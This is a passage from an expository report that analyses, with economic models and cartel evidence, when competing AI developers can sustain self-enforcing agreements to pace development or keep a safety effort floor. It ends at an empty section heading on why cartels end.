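A lasting advantage doesn't always undermine cooperation. In *Collusive Market Structure Under Learning-By-Doing and Increasing Returns*, Mookherjee and Ray (1991) studied firms that gain a lasting advantage by learning from past production. They found that this learning doesn't make it harder for a given number of firms to collude by sharing a market. Among AI developers, whether a lead undermines cooperation therefore depends heavily on how much a rival can still hurt a breacher that has pulled ahead, and on whether restraint can prevent a disaster or only delay it.

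### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models both a lasting lead and a shared disaster. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed of development from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it never falls. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1, so a firm that keeps racing eventually passes it.

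The more advanced firm sets the frontier. There is no risk unless the frontier is above the threshold. Then a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, λ, is the average rate at which disasters arrive. If λ stayed at 0.7, two firms that kept racing past the threshold would survive for an average of 1.4 units of time after crossing it.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). As before, α measures how much the firm's own progress helps it, and β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. Since α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount later profits at rate r.

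If the hazard is constant, two firms that start level at the threshold can expect the following totals, per unit of current profit:

- Pacing forever, with both moving at speed g: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Racing forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Comparing the two totals gives the condition for pacing stated earlier, that λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a firm that slows down alone. When both firms slow from speed 1 to speed g, each loses some growth from its own progress but is hurt less by its rival's. A firm that slows alone doesn't get that benefit, so it gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − g)α. If that firm is the leader and is at the threshold, slowing down also removes the hazard. Above the higher cutoff, the leader then does better by slowing down for a while, even if the rival never does.

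With the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and with r = 3, the results are:

| Hazard | In the example | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing but not permanent racing |

These results concern firms that respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

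In the middle range, the leader gains by waiting only if its rival will slow down afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard equivalent to a constant 0.9. The leader stands at the threshold, 0.1 units of capability ahead, and can slow to speed g until its rival draws level 0.2 units of time later. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's payoff is 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If both firms pace once they are level, it gets 0.370. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in an assurance game.

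Large leads make waiting less attractive. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.7, a leader at the threshold would wait only if its lead was below about 0.1 units of capability, where it earns at most 34% more than its rival. At a hazard of 0.9, it would wait even if it earned 2.4 times as much as its rival.

### The threat of racing

Firms that remember past behaviour can also use a grim trigger, racing permanently after any departure from pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 3 is the earlier result that this works exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing at every point along the way. The result requires that a firm's own progress raise its profits at a proportional rate of at least α, that its rival's progress never help it, and that the hazard never exceed (1 − g)α. Profits don't have to be exponential.

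In the race, no credible threat could be harsher than racing in response to a breach. A firm can always go at full speed, and the worst its rival can then do is race too. Racing is also credible, because below the higher cutoff it is the best reply to a rival that races. In the running example, by contrast, a rival can spend less than 5% on safety, which hurts the breacher more than ending the agreement would.

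Firms see each other's speed and react at once, so a firm that breaches never gets a head start. The condition therefore has no term for a one-time gain like the 2.5 units in the running example.

The threat would be less convincing if the firms could cancel it. Both prefer pacing, so after a breach they might agree to forgive each other, as discussed earlier under renegotiation. In the race, though, they soon lose this opportunity, because once capabilities are above the threshold, the firms must pause under continuing risk until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.7, two level firms would prefer this pause to racing on only if it lasted less than 0.07 units of time, and racing for just 0.07 units would make the required pause that long. At a hazard of 0.9, both figures rise to about 0.12.

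This also limits when an agreement can begin. If capabilities are already well ahead of safety when the firms start negotiating, each may prefer to race, even though both would have kept an agreement made earlier.

Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms can earn more by taking turns than by pacing if they are patient enough (r + λ below α) and the hazard is between the cutoffs. One races while the other waits, and then they swap. But this takes capabilities past the safety threshold and so exposes the public to the risk of disaster.

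### How long a hidden lead can grow

Rivals usually see a model only when its developer releases it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability internally and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create risk and become visible to the rival. A breacher can race unseen for L units of time and build a lead of (1 − g)L. It keeps this lead after the rival responds, because the rival can match its speed but can't go faster. In the earlier formula with fixed payoffs, the breacher's advantage disappears once its rivals respond.

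With a constant hazard, a breach is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / (r − α + β + λ), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first term covers the time when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race that follows. Between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if B(L) is no more than the value of pacing, which is 0.4 in the example (Proposition 4).

| Hazard λ | Value of racing together | Longest lag | Lead a breacher builds in that time |
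|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | No limit | – |

At λ = 0.7, a breacher that went undetected for 0.20 units of time would earn about 10% more throughout the race than if it had started level. This gain just offsets the risk, so a firm would do better to breach if detection took any longer. At λ = 0.9, detection can take three times as long before breaching becomes worthwhile.

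At a hazard of 1 or more, no threat is necessary. Each firm can pace regardless of what it sees, because a firm that outran the threshold would itself create the danger. But firms may still not start pacing. In the version with a lag, joint racing remains a Nash equilibrium at every level of risk, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, since the rival then sets the frontier.

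Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, and suggest embedded evaluators as one way to do it. At λ = 0.7, reducing the lag from 0.3 to 0.15 units would make a failing agreement hold. But if the hazard is below 0.5, pacing fails even with the shortest lag.

### Why more danger makes restraint easier

A disaster would end the breacher's profits along with its rival's. In the model, the hazard works like an extra discount rate that applies only to firms that race. Raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 shortens the average race from 1.4 to 1.1 units of time, so a breacher has less time to profit from its lead. This makes the punishment harsher without any extra action by the firms. Price-fixing firms have no comparable reason for restraint, since undercutting a rival doesn't endanger the whole market.

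The hazard has to be high compared with the growth that racing adds. If one unit of time is ten years, the firms in the example discount profits at 30% a year, and their profits grow 10% a year when both race. A λ of 0.7 is then a risk of about 7% a year, and the longest tolerable lag is two years. If one unit is a single year, profits nearly triple every year when both race, the risk is about 50% a year, and the longest tolerable lag is about ten weeks.

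Leading AI developers have recently been closer to the second case. Suppose racing instead of pacing adds 0.5 to the yearly growth rate of profits. A purely self-interested firm would then pace only if it expected at least a 39% chance of disaster each year. That threshold is high, but the model overstates it by leaving out two things. Firms in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting even part of it would make pacing easier to sustain. The model also omits that very fast growth can't last forever, which reduces what a firm gives up by slowing down.

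### When stopping is final and news is slow

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models a more drastic choice, in which a firm that stops can never resume. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears, but they keep earning from the technology they already have.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition advances the frontier only to the point where a firm would stop developing if its rival's technology stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too, so neither has reason to continue. If profits are exponential and the hazard λ is constant and greater than α, the firms are already at this point and stop immediately.

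Slow news can prevent this. Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay that averages 1/ω. In the meantime, the firm that stopped earns less and less as its rival advances, and a disaster can still strike. Fudenberg and Koh find that endless racing becomes an equilibrium when ω is below

rα / (λ − α + β)

Firms therefore need faster news if they are impatient or if progress is very profitable. They can manage with slower news if the technology is more dangerous or a rival's progress hurts them more.

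With the paper's own values of r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 1/15, which allows an average delay of up to 15 units of time. This is lenient, given that a disaster would strike after one unit on average if both firms kept racing. The delay can be this long because stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit and endless racing only 1.2, so even a small chance that the news will arrive in time justifies stopping first. At r = 1, stopping together is worth only 1, and the longest average delay falls to 1.5 units.

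When news travels faster than the limit requires, firms always stop eventually, but each wants the other to stop first. The firm that stops second gains a small lead while it waits for the news. The resulting delay is limited because the lead shrinks as detection gets faster, but every moment of joint racing carries the same risk. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news is fast enough, the average distance the firms go beyond the limit is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

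### Doubts about the rival

The requirement becomes stricter once firms have the doubts described earlier, that a rival may be of a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", in contrast to a rational one that weighs profits against risks. A developer that thought the danger imaginary would behave in the same way. With the paper's numbers and an average delay of 2 units, there are three zones of trust:

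| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Every equilibrium is an endless race, which ends in disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or may never stop |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows |

In the highest zone, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational. At even odds, the chance is at most about 4%, and at four to one, at most 0.3%.

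The boundaries are low because these firms are very patient. With an average delay of half a unit, a firm at r = 0.1 would enter the highest zone once it believed there was an 8% chance that its rival was rational, while a firm at r = 1 would need 49%. Impatient developers therefore need faster news and much more trust in each other.

Faster detection can make matters worse at first. Rational firms can stop racing in two ways: one can stop first and hope that the other follows, or both can stop on the same date. Faster detection helps with the first way, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing past the common date until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. This makes waiting more tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

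If firms see an 8% chance that their rival is rational and news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, they can still stop together, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. With average delays between 2.3 and 0.56 units, waiting is safe enough that they can't sustain a common stopping date, but news is still too slow for either to stop first, so every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56 units, stopping first is worthwhile, and the firms can again end the race. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore remove the only basis for cooperation, unless it sped up news enough for one developer to stop first.

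A safety effort floor is less exposed to this problem because developers can reverse it. In the running example, a developer that adopts the floor first loses 2.5 units per period if its rival doesn't follow, but only until it finds out. It can also start with a small increase in safety effort. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if stopping were reversible, the threat to resume could lead firms to stop earlier, but could also sustain races that go beyond the limit.

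Their other caveat reverses the effect of danger itself. Suppose that advanced systems stay dangerous after development stops and that safety never catches up. Stopping then avoids only the additional risk from further progress. A firm's rule is to continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds

(increase in the hazard from further progress) / (r + current hazard)

If each further unit of capability raises profits at a rate of 0.3 and adds 0.06 to the hazard, and r is 0.1, then at a current hazard of 0.05 the ratio is 0.06/(0.1 + 0.05) = 0.4. This exceeds 0.3, so the firm stops. At a current hazard of 0.2, the ratio is 0.2 and the firm continues, because a firm that already expects a disaster has less future left to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more danger still favours restraint because a pause eventually ends the risk.

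### What a safety effort floor would change

Both models are about how fast developers move, but a floor is about the share of their resources they spend on safety. In the first model, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and the second has no safety research at all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes a similar simplification. It suggests letting each developer choose how much to invest in safety research, with diminishing returns, but leaves the full analysis to a companion paper.

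Slower development can improve safety even if the amount of safety research stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this argument using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as capabilities stay within the range that safety research can handle. When capabilities advance more slowly, researchers have more time before each new level arrives. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold captures this effect because it rises with time. But it leaves out the purpose of a floor, which is to make the threshold rise faster by moving people and compute to safety.

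If a floor raised the speed of safety progress, g, from 0.5 to 0.6, the two cutoffs in the constant-hazard example would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 1 to 0.8. At λ = 0.7, the longest lag at which pacing could hold would rise from 0.20 to 0.55 units of time. At λ = 0.45, pacing would fail alone but succeed with the floor. Faster safety progress lets firms that pace grow faster without added risk, so they have more to lose if the agreement collapses.

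A firm that paces also has spare capacity, since it could develop faster than it does. In the model, the firm gives up nothing by using that capacity for safety work. In practice it would give up something, and each developer would prefer its rival to do the work, because a higher threshold benefits both. The prisoner's dilemma from the running example would then recur within the pacing agreement, and evaluators would have to check safety effort as well as speed.

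A floor without pacing does less, and its value depends on how risk grows. Suppose a 10% floor lowers the firms' top speed from 1 to 0.9 and raises g from 0.5 to 0.6, but capabilities still outrun safety. If the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, each firm's payoff falls from 0.345 to 0.333, because the firm grows more slowly and faces the same danger. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance from safety, at a rate that also makes unrestricted racing worth 0.345. The floor then raises the payoff to 0.370, because capabilities pull away from safety at a speed of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Developers would have reason to want a floor on its own only if they believed that narrowing the gap reduced the risk, even without closing it.

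*Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to combine the two. Much safety research evaluates risks, and an evaluation loses much of its value if a developer can't slow down when the result is bad. A floor alone would support such evaluations without giving anyone the ability to act on the results.

Faster safety progress doesn't rule out racing, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises steadily from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost the maximum speed of development. To avoid a race, developers would still have to expect restraint from each other.

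Both firms in these models also know the hazard and agree on it. In the example, a developer that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would value racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, and would race whatever its rival believed.

### Leaders, laggards and shared technology

Fudenberg and Koh's two firms have the same abilities and preferences, but real developers start from different positions. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader and a laggard can make a self-enforcing agreement. The players in their model are states, but Stafford and Trager note that the same structure fits other races to a milestone.

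In each period, both states decide whether to do research. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner permanently, and harms the loser permanently. At the end of each period, the more advanced state can share some of its knowledge.

In the agreement Stafford and Trager study, the laggard stops its research. In return, the leader shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either breaks the agreement, both revert to what they would have done without it. Under the agreement, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

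Whether this works depends on the size of the gap. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the two sides cooperate when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing. When such advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts an agreement.

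Higher stakes can also help sustain cooperation here. In the same example, if losing the race lowers a firm's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, no gap allows cooperation, because the leader has less to fear from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries. Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion, but in their model firms hold back because of the shared disaster rather than the fear of losing.

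Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology succeeds. Under a payment scheme the gap keeps growing, and the leader may eventually be so far ahead that it no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this resumes racing while it still has a chance. The leader anticipates that and stops paying sooner, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period until the agreement collapses. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. For the same reason, developers that agreed on a safety effort floor might sustain it longer by sharing some of their research with members that had fallen behind.

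The agreement can also survive poor monitoring. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if an accident occurs. The laggard still complies for some parameter values, for instance if transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely or costly. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader must share one at fixed intervals. An honest leader that has made too few discoveries may then have nothing left to share, in which case the agreement collapses even though nobody has cheated.

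Stafford and Trager compare their agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The comparison is only suggestive, because security guarantees also discouraged proliferation, some historians doubt that the United States saw the treaty as such a trade, and some studies find that civilian assistance made recipients more likely to seek weapons.

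The agreement's main weakness for safety is that it restrains only the laggard. The leader keeps developing as before, though with less pressure to cut corners, and the model doesn't include safety spending. A laggard could demand a safety effort floor from the leader as one condition of staying out, and enforce it with the same threat to resume research. The threat would work only while the laggard stayed close behind, so the leader would have to keep sharing its discoveries as well as its safety accounts.

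## How many developers join, and who stays outside

Five AI developers signed the White House Accord, and many more did not. A larger group can agree on a higher safety effort floor, but its members are harder to monitor, and each has more reason to let the others do the work.

### More members, the same patience

Suppose that n equally placed developers each earn the sum of everyone's safety shares, less 0.1 times the square of their own. Each still spends 5% when acting alone. But a point of safety effort now brings n units in total, so the best joint share is 5% × n, which is 10% for two developers and 25% for five. With that floor, the payoffs are:

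- C = 2.5n²
- D = 5n² − 5n + 2.5
- N = 5n − 2.5

The gain from a breach, D − C, is 2.5(n − 1)², and D − N is 5(n − 1)². Their ratio is one half, so the grim trigger needs a δ of 0.5 however many developers take part. If the floor stayed at 10% as the group grew, the required δ would fall to 0.5/(n − 1). With five developers it would be 0.125, because a breacher would lose the extra effort of four rivals instead of one.

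A price cartel becomes harder to sustain as it grows. Suppose n equal firms share a monopoly profit of π. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and competition then drives everyone's profit to zero. Each firm complies only if

δ ≥ (π − π/n) / π = 1 − 1/n

which is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. A price cutter captures every rival's customers, so in a larger cartel it has more to take and a smaller share of its own to protect. A developer that breaches the safety effort floor saves its own costs but takes nothing from its rivals.

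The two cases are more alike in the earlier variant, where developers compete directly for customers. If half a unit passes between every pair of developers for each point of difference, the required δ is 0.5 for two or three developers, 0.56 for four and 0.63 for ten.

### Why numbers still hurt

If developers can see only the industry's total safety effort, a single breach is harder to notice in a large group. When one member drops its effort to 5%, the total falls by 25% in a group of two but by only 9% in a group of ten.

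A separate signal for each developer would show whom to suspect, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose each developer's review has a detection rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and any bad signal ends the floor for everyone. The required level of patience, δ, is 0.62 with two members, 0.72 with five and 0.93 with ten. With twelve, no level is enough. Penalizing only the accused developer avoids this problem.

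A response also requires more developers to act. With five developers and a 25% floor, a developer that breaches gains 40 units, and each rival that drops to 5% in response reduces the breacher's payoff by 20 units per period. If only three of the four rivals respond instead of all four, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If only two respond, the breacher earns as much afterward as before the breach, so the threat doesn't deter it at any δ.

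One impatient developer can limit the common floor. If four of the five developers are patient but the fifth has a δ of 0.1, the highest floor that all five can keep is 9%, and each earns 36.9. The four would do better to leave the fifth out and keep a 20% floor, which earns them 45 each. They would do better still to include the fifth at a lower floor. If the fifth spends 13.9% and the others spend 25%, all five comply and the patient four earn 51.4 each.

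### The decision to join

*On the Stability of Collusion*, by d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz, quotes the economist George Stigler's 1950 observation that firms' combined profits are highest when they all act together, however many there are. But an individual firm may still not want to join. *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, by d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, models cartels that set a price for other firms to follow, and shows that the firms outside get a disproportionate share of the benefits. It also proves that with finitely many equal firms, some cartel is always stable, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

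The same test works for a safety effort floor. Suppose k of six developers join and adopt the floor that is best for them, 5% × k, while the others spend 5%. If a member leaves, the rest lower their floor to 5% × (k − 1).

| Members | Floor | Each member earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 30 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 15% | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 50 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 25% | 67.5 | 87.5 |
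| 6 | 30% | 90 | 127.5 |

The largest coalition that no member wants to leave has three members, each of whom would earn the same by leaving. This limit doesn't depend on the total number of developers. In a coalition of k members, a member earns at least as much by staying only if (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which rules out every k above 3. With six developers, a coalition of three raises total safety effort by only a fifth as much as a coalition of all six would.

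Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the similarly pessimistic result that an agreement achieves little when many countries share an environmental resource. This holds both in a model where countries decide whether to join and in a repeated game where they can renegotiate punishments.

Repeated play can keep all six developers together if the others would respond to a departure by abandoning the floor. A developer that left would then earn 152.5 for one period and 27.5 in every later one, so it would stay if its discount factor δ were at least 0.5. But the five others would rather keep a 25% floor among themselves, which earns them 67.5 each, than abandon it entirely. If a developer expects them to keep that floor, it expects to earn 127.5 in every later period and would leave whatever its δ.

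The penance described earlier, in which the breacher keeps to the floor for a period while the others drop to 5%, also works poorly in larger groups. A single punisher gains from it, and two break even. With four developers, each of the three punishers would earn 32.5 during the penance but 40 by forgiving the breach.

Members may still stay in a larger coalition if they look further ahead. If one of five members left, the remaining four would not be stable, so another would leave and the coalition would shrink to three. The first to leave would then earn 57.5 as an outsider, less than the 67.5 it earns as a member, so it stays. By this reasoning, coalitions of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 are stable, but those of other sizes up to 12 are not. Kamijo and Nakanishi likewise found that relatively large price-leadership cartels can last if firms look ahead and the cartel can vary its prices to influence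 outsiders.

### Leaders and laggards

Developers with different costs may need different floors. Suppose safety effort costs the leader twice as much as the laggard, because the capability work the leader gives up is worth twice as much. The leader's cost is 0.2 × s², and the laggard's is still 0.1 × s². Without an agreement, the leader spends 2.5% and earns 6.25, and the laggard spends 5% and earns 5. The leader would reject any equal floor, because the most it could earn under one is 5, at a floor of 5%.

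Unequal floors solve this problem. If the leader spends 5% and the laggard 8%, they earn 8 and 6.6 respectively, for a total of 14.6, close to the maximum of 15. Both comply if each has a δ of at least 0.42.

The laggard may have an extra reason to breach if breaching would let it catch up. With a δ of 0.78, it complies unless catching up brings a one-time gain of more than about 4.7 units. If the leader also paid the laggard 1 unit per period, that limit would rise to about 8.2. The leader would still comply, since it needs a δ of at least 0.75 when making this payment.

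The leader could make this payment in computing power. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists shared compute for safety work as one way AI companies could cooperate, partly because it would support smaller developers. An evaluator would have to check that the recipient didn't use the compute for capability research.

A lower floor for the leader would invite suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which is winning the race, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Each developer would also have a reason to exaggerate how much safety work costs it.

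Rapid changes in position might make unequal floors easier to accept, because developers that can't tell who will lead next year may agree to a rule that favours whoever is ahead. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google's best model was close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, a new Anthropic model had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

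### How far behind the outsiders are

Some possible outsiders are American, such as Amazon and Microsoft. Felstead lists both as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, but neither signed the Accord. The absence of Chinese developers is a larger gap in any American agreement. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, so bringing in one or two Chinese companies would still leave many outside.

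Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

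Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

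These estimates depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, but a small difference in scores can represent months of progress. All these comparisons use released models, so they miss any lead American companies have in unreleased ones.

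### What lead would be enough

A floor takes only a modest share of resources away from capability work, so members would lose their lead over outsiders slowly. Suppose members currently spend 5% of their resources on safety, their progress is proportional to what they spend on capabilities, and outsiders continue at full speed. A 10% floor would cut members' capability spending from 95% to 90% of their resources, and they would lose about 0.6 months of their lead each year.

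If members would abandon the floor once an outsider caught up, at a date they can't predict, the agreement's expected life is shorter. The patient developers from the earlier example (ρ = 0.5) can keep a floor that needs a δ of 0.5 if they expect to stay ahead for at least 1.1 years on average. The last column shows the lead this requires, assuming that pacing at half speed needs the same patience.

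| Members' policy | Lead lost per year | Time to lose a 4-month lead | Time to lose a 7-month lead | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% floor (best for two members) | 0.6 months | 6.3 years | 11 years | 0.7 months |
| 20% floor (best for four members) | 1.9 months | 2.1 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 months |
| Half-speed pacing | 6 months | 8 months | 14 months | 6.8 months |

The current gap is more than enough for either floor but barely enough for half-speed pacing. The figures for floors may be too optimistic if AI systems come to do most AI research, because small differences in resources could then compound.

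### Whether outsiders make a floor futile

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that American restraint helps a rival. Amodei shares part of this concern, and in November he rejected a pause partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. For instance, Bauschard asks how a small advantage in frontier models would become military domination.

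The number of outsiders matters as well as their speed. In the variant with direct rivalry for customers, each point of a member's safety effort brings every member one unit, but the member making the effort loses half a unit to each outsider. If competition would drive everyone's safety effort to zero without an agreement, a floor benefits its members only if there are fewer than twice as many outsiders as members, so three members could tolerate at most five outsiders. If the outsiders' weaker models let each of them take only 0.1 units per point, three members could tolerate up to 29.

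Supporters of American-only pacing also question whether outsiders would continue at full speed. *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing the release of new American capabilities could slow both countries. The essay calls this speculation and notes that Chinese researchers have pioneered important techniques. If half of outsiders' progress depended on members' progress, members pacing at half speed would lose three months of their lead each year instead of six, and a seven-month lead would last 28 months.

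Some evidence supports this dependence. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic argues that distillation, or training a model on another's outputs, can bring China within a few months of the frontier but not past it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting distillation, but a shortage of computing power also limits China's developers. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

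The futility argument is more persuasive for dangers that don't require a frontier model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A floor among American companies would not prevent such attacks, though the companies' safety research could help defend against them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly has a similar gap, since it doesn't yet cover open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

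## Evidence from price-fixing cartels and from experiments

No group of AI developers has yet tried to keep a safety effort floor, so evidence about self-enforcing agreements has to come from other settings. Price-fixing cartels provide the largest real-world record. Their members are rivals who are always tempted to cheat, and because price-fixing is usually illegal, they can't ask a court to enforce the terms. Laboratory experiments are less like real business, but the experimenters set the payoffs and see every choice, including those a company would hide.

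### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed the research and found that cartel lifetimes vary widely. Many cartels collapsed within a year, which fits many economists' assumption that cheating soon destroys a cartel, but many others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades. Average lives in the large samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. In 19 industries with detailed case studies, 50 cartels had a median life of six years and a mean of 14. A few very long-lived cartels raised the mean, such as the De Beers diamond cartel, which went a hundred years before its first breakdown.

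In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) later studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They found that the cartels lasted a mean of 8.1 years and a median of seven. Just under a tenth lasted two years or less, and a third of those that lasted more than five years lasted more than ten.

A mean life of 8.1 years corresponds to an ending rate of about 0.12 a year. The earlier calculations assumed that rivalry between AI developers ends at a rate of 0.5 a year in the patient case and 1.5 in the impatient one, so the cartels had a longer horizon than the developers in either case. But most of the cartels sold industrial goods such as food additives, steel and graphite, and the leading position in those markets probably changes hands less often than in AI.

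Some cartels formally existed for years with little effect on prices, so an agreement's survival doesn't prove that it worked. A 10% floor could survive in the same way if developers kept widening the definition of safety effort until the floor required nothing of them.

Cartels also tend to collapse and form again, which makes it hard to measure how long they last. Copper producers formed five cartels between 1888 and 1968, lasting two, four, six, four and 19 years. Some industries learned from their failures. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894. They formed another in 1906 that lasted 50 years, helped by their earlier experience and a stronger industry association.

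### Cartels that nobody discovered

Most samples contain only discovered cartels, and in many of them prosecutors selected the cases. This probably makes cartels look more durable than they are, since a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention.

The bias can be large. Suppose half of all cartels last one year and half last nine, so the true average is five years. Suppose each year of operation carries a 10% chance of leaving evidence that investigators later find. Investigators would then discover 10% of the short-lived cartels and 61% of the long-lived ones, and the average duration in their sample would be 7.9 years.

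The samples also leave out rivals that discussed an agreement but never reached one, so they can't show how often such attempts succeed. They omit firms in highly concentrated industries that keep prices up without ever meeting. For AI developers, the cartel record is therefore better evidence about how rivals maintain an agreement than about their chances of reaching one.

Changes in law enforcement alter the sample too. In 1993 the US Department of Justice began offering automatic amnesty to the first cartel member that confessed before an investigation started. Tougher enforcement may quickly break up the weakest cartels, so investigators mainly find stronger ones. Consistent with this, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels caught after 1998 had lasted longer than those caught between 1995 and 1998.

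### Why cartels end

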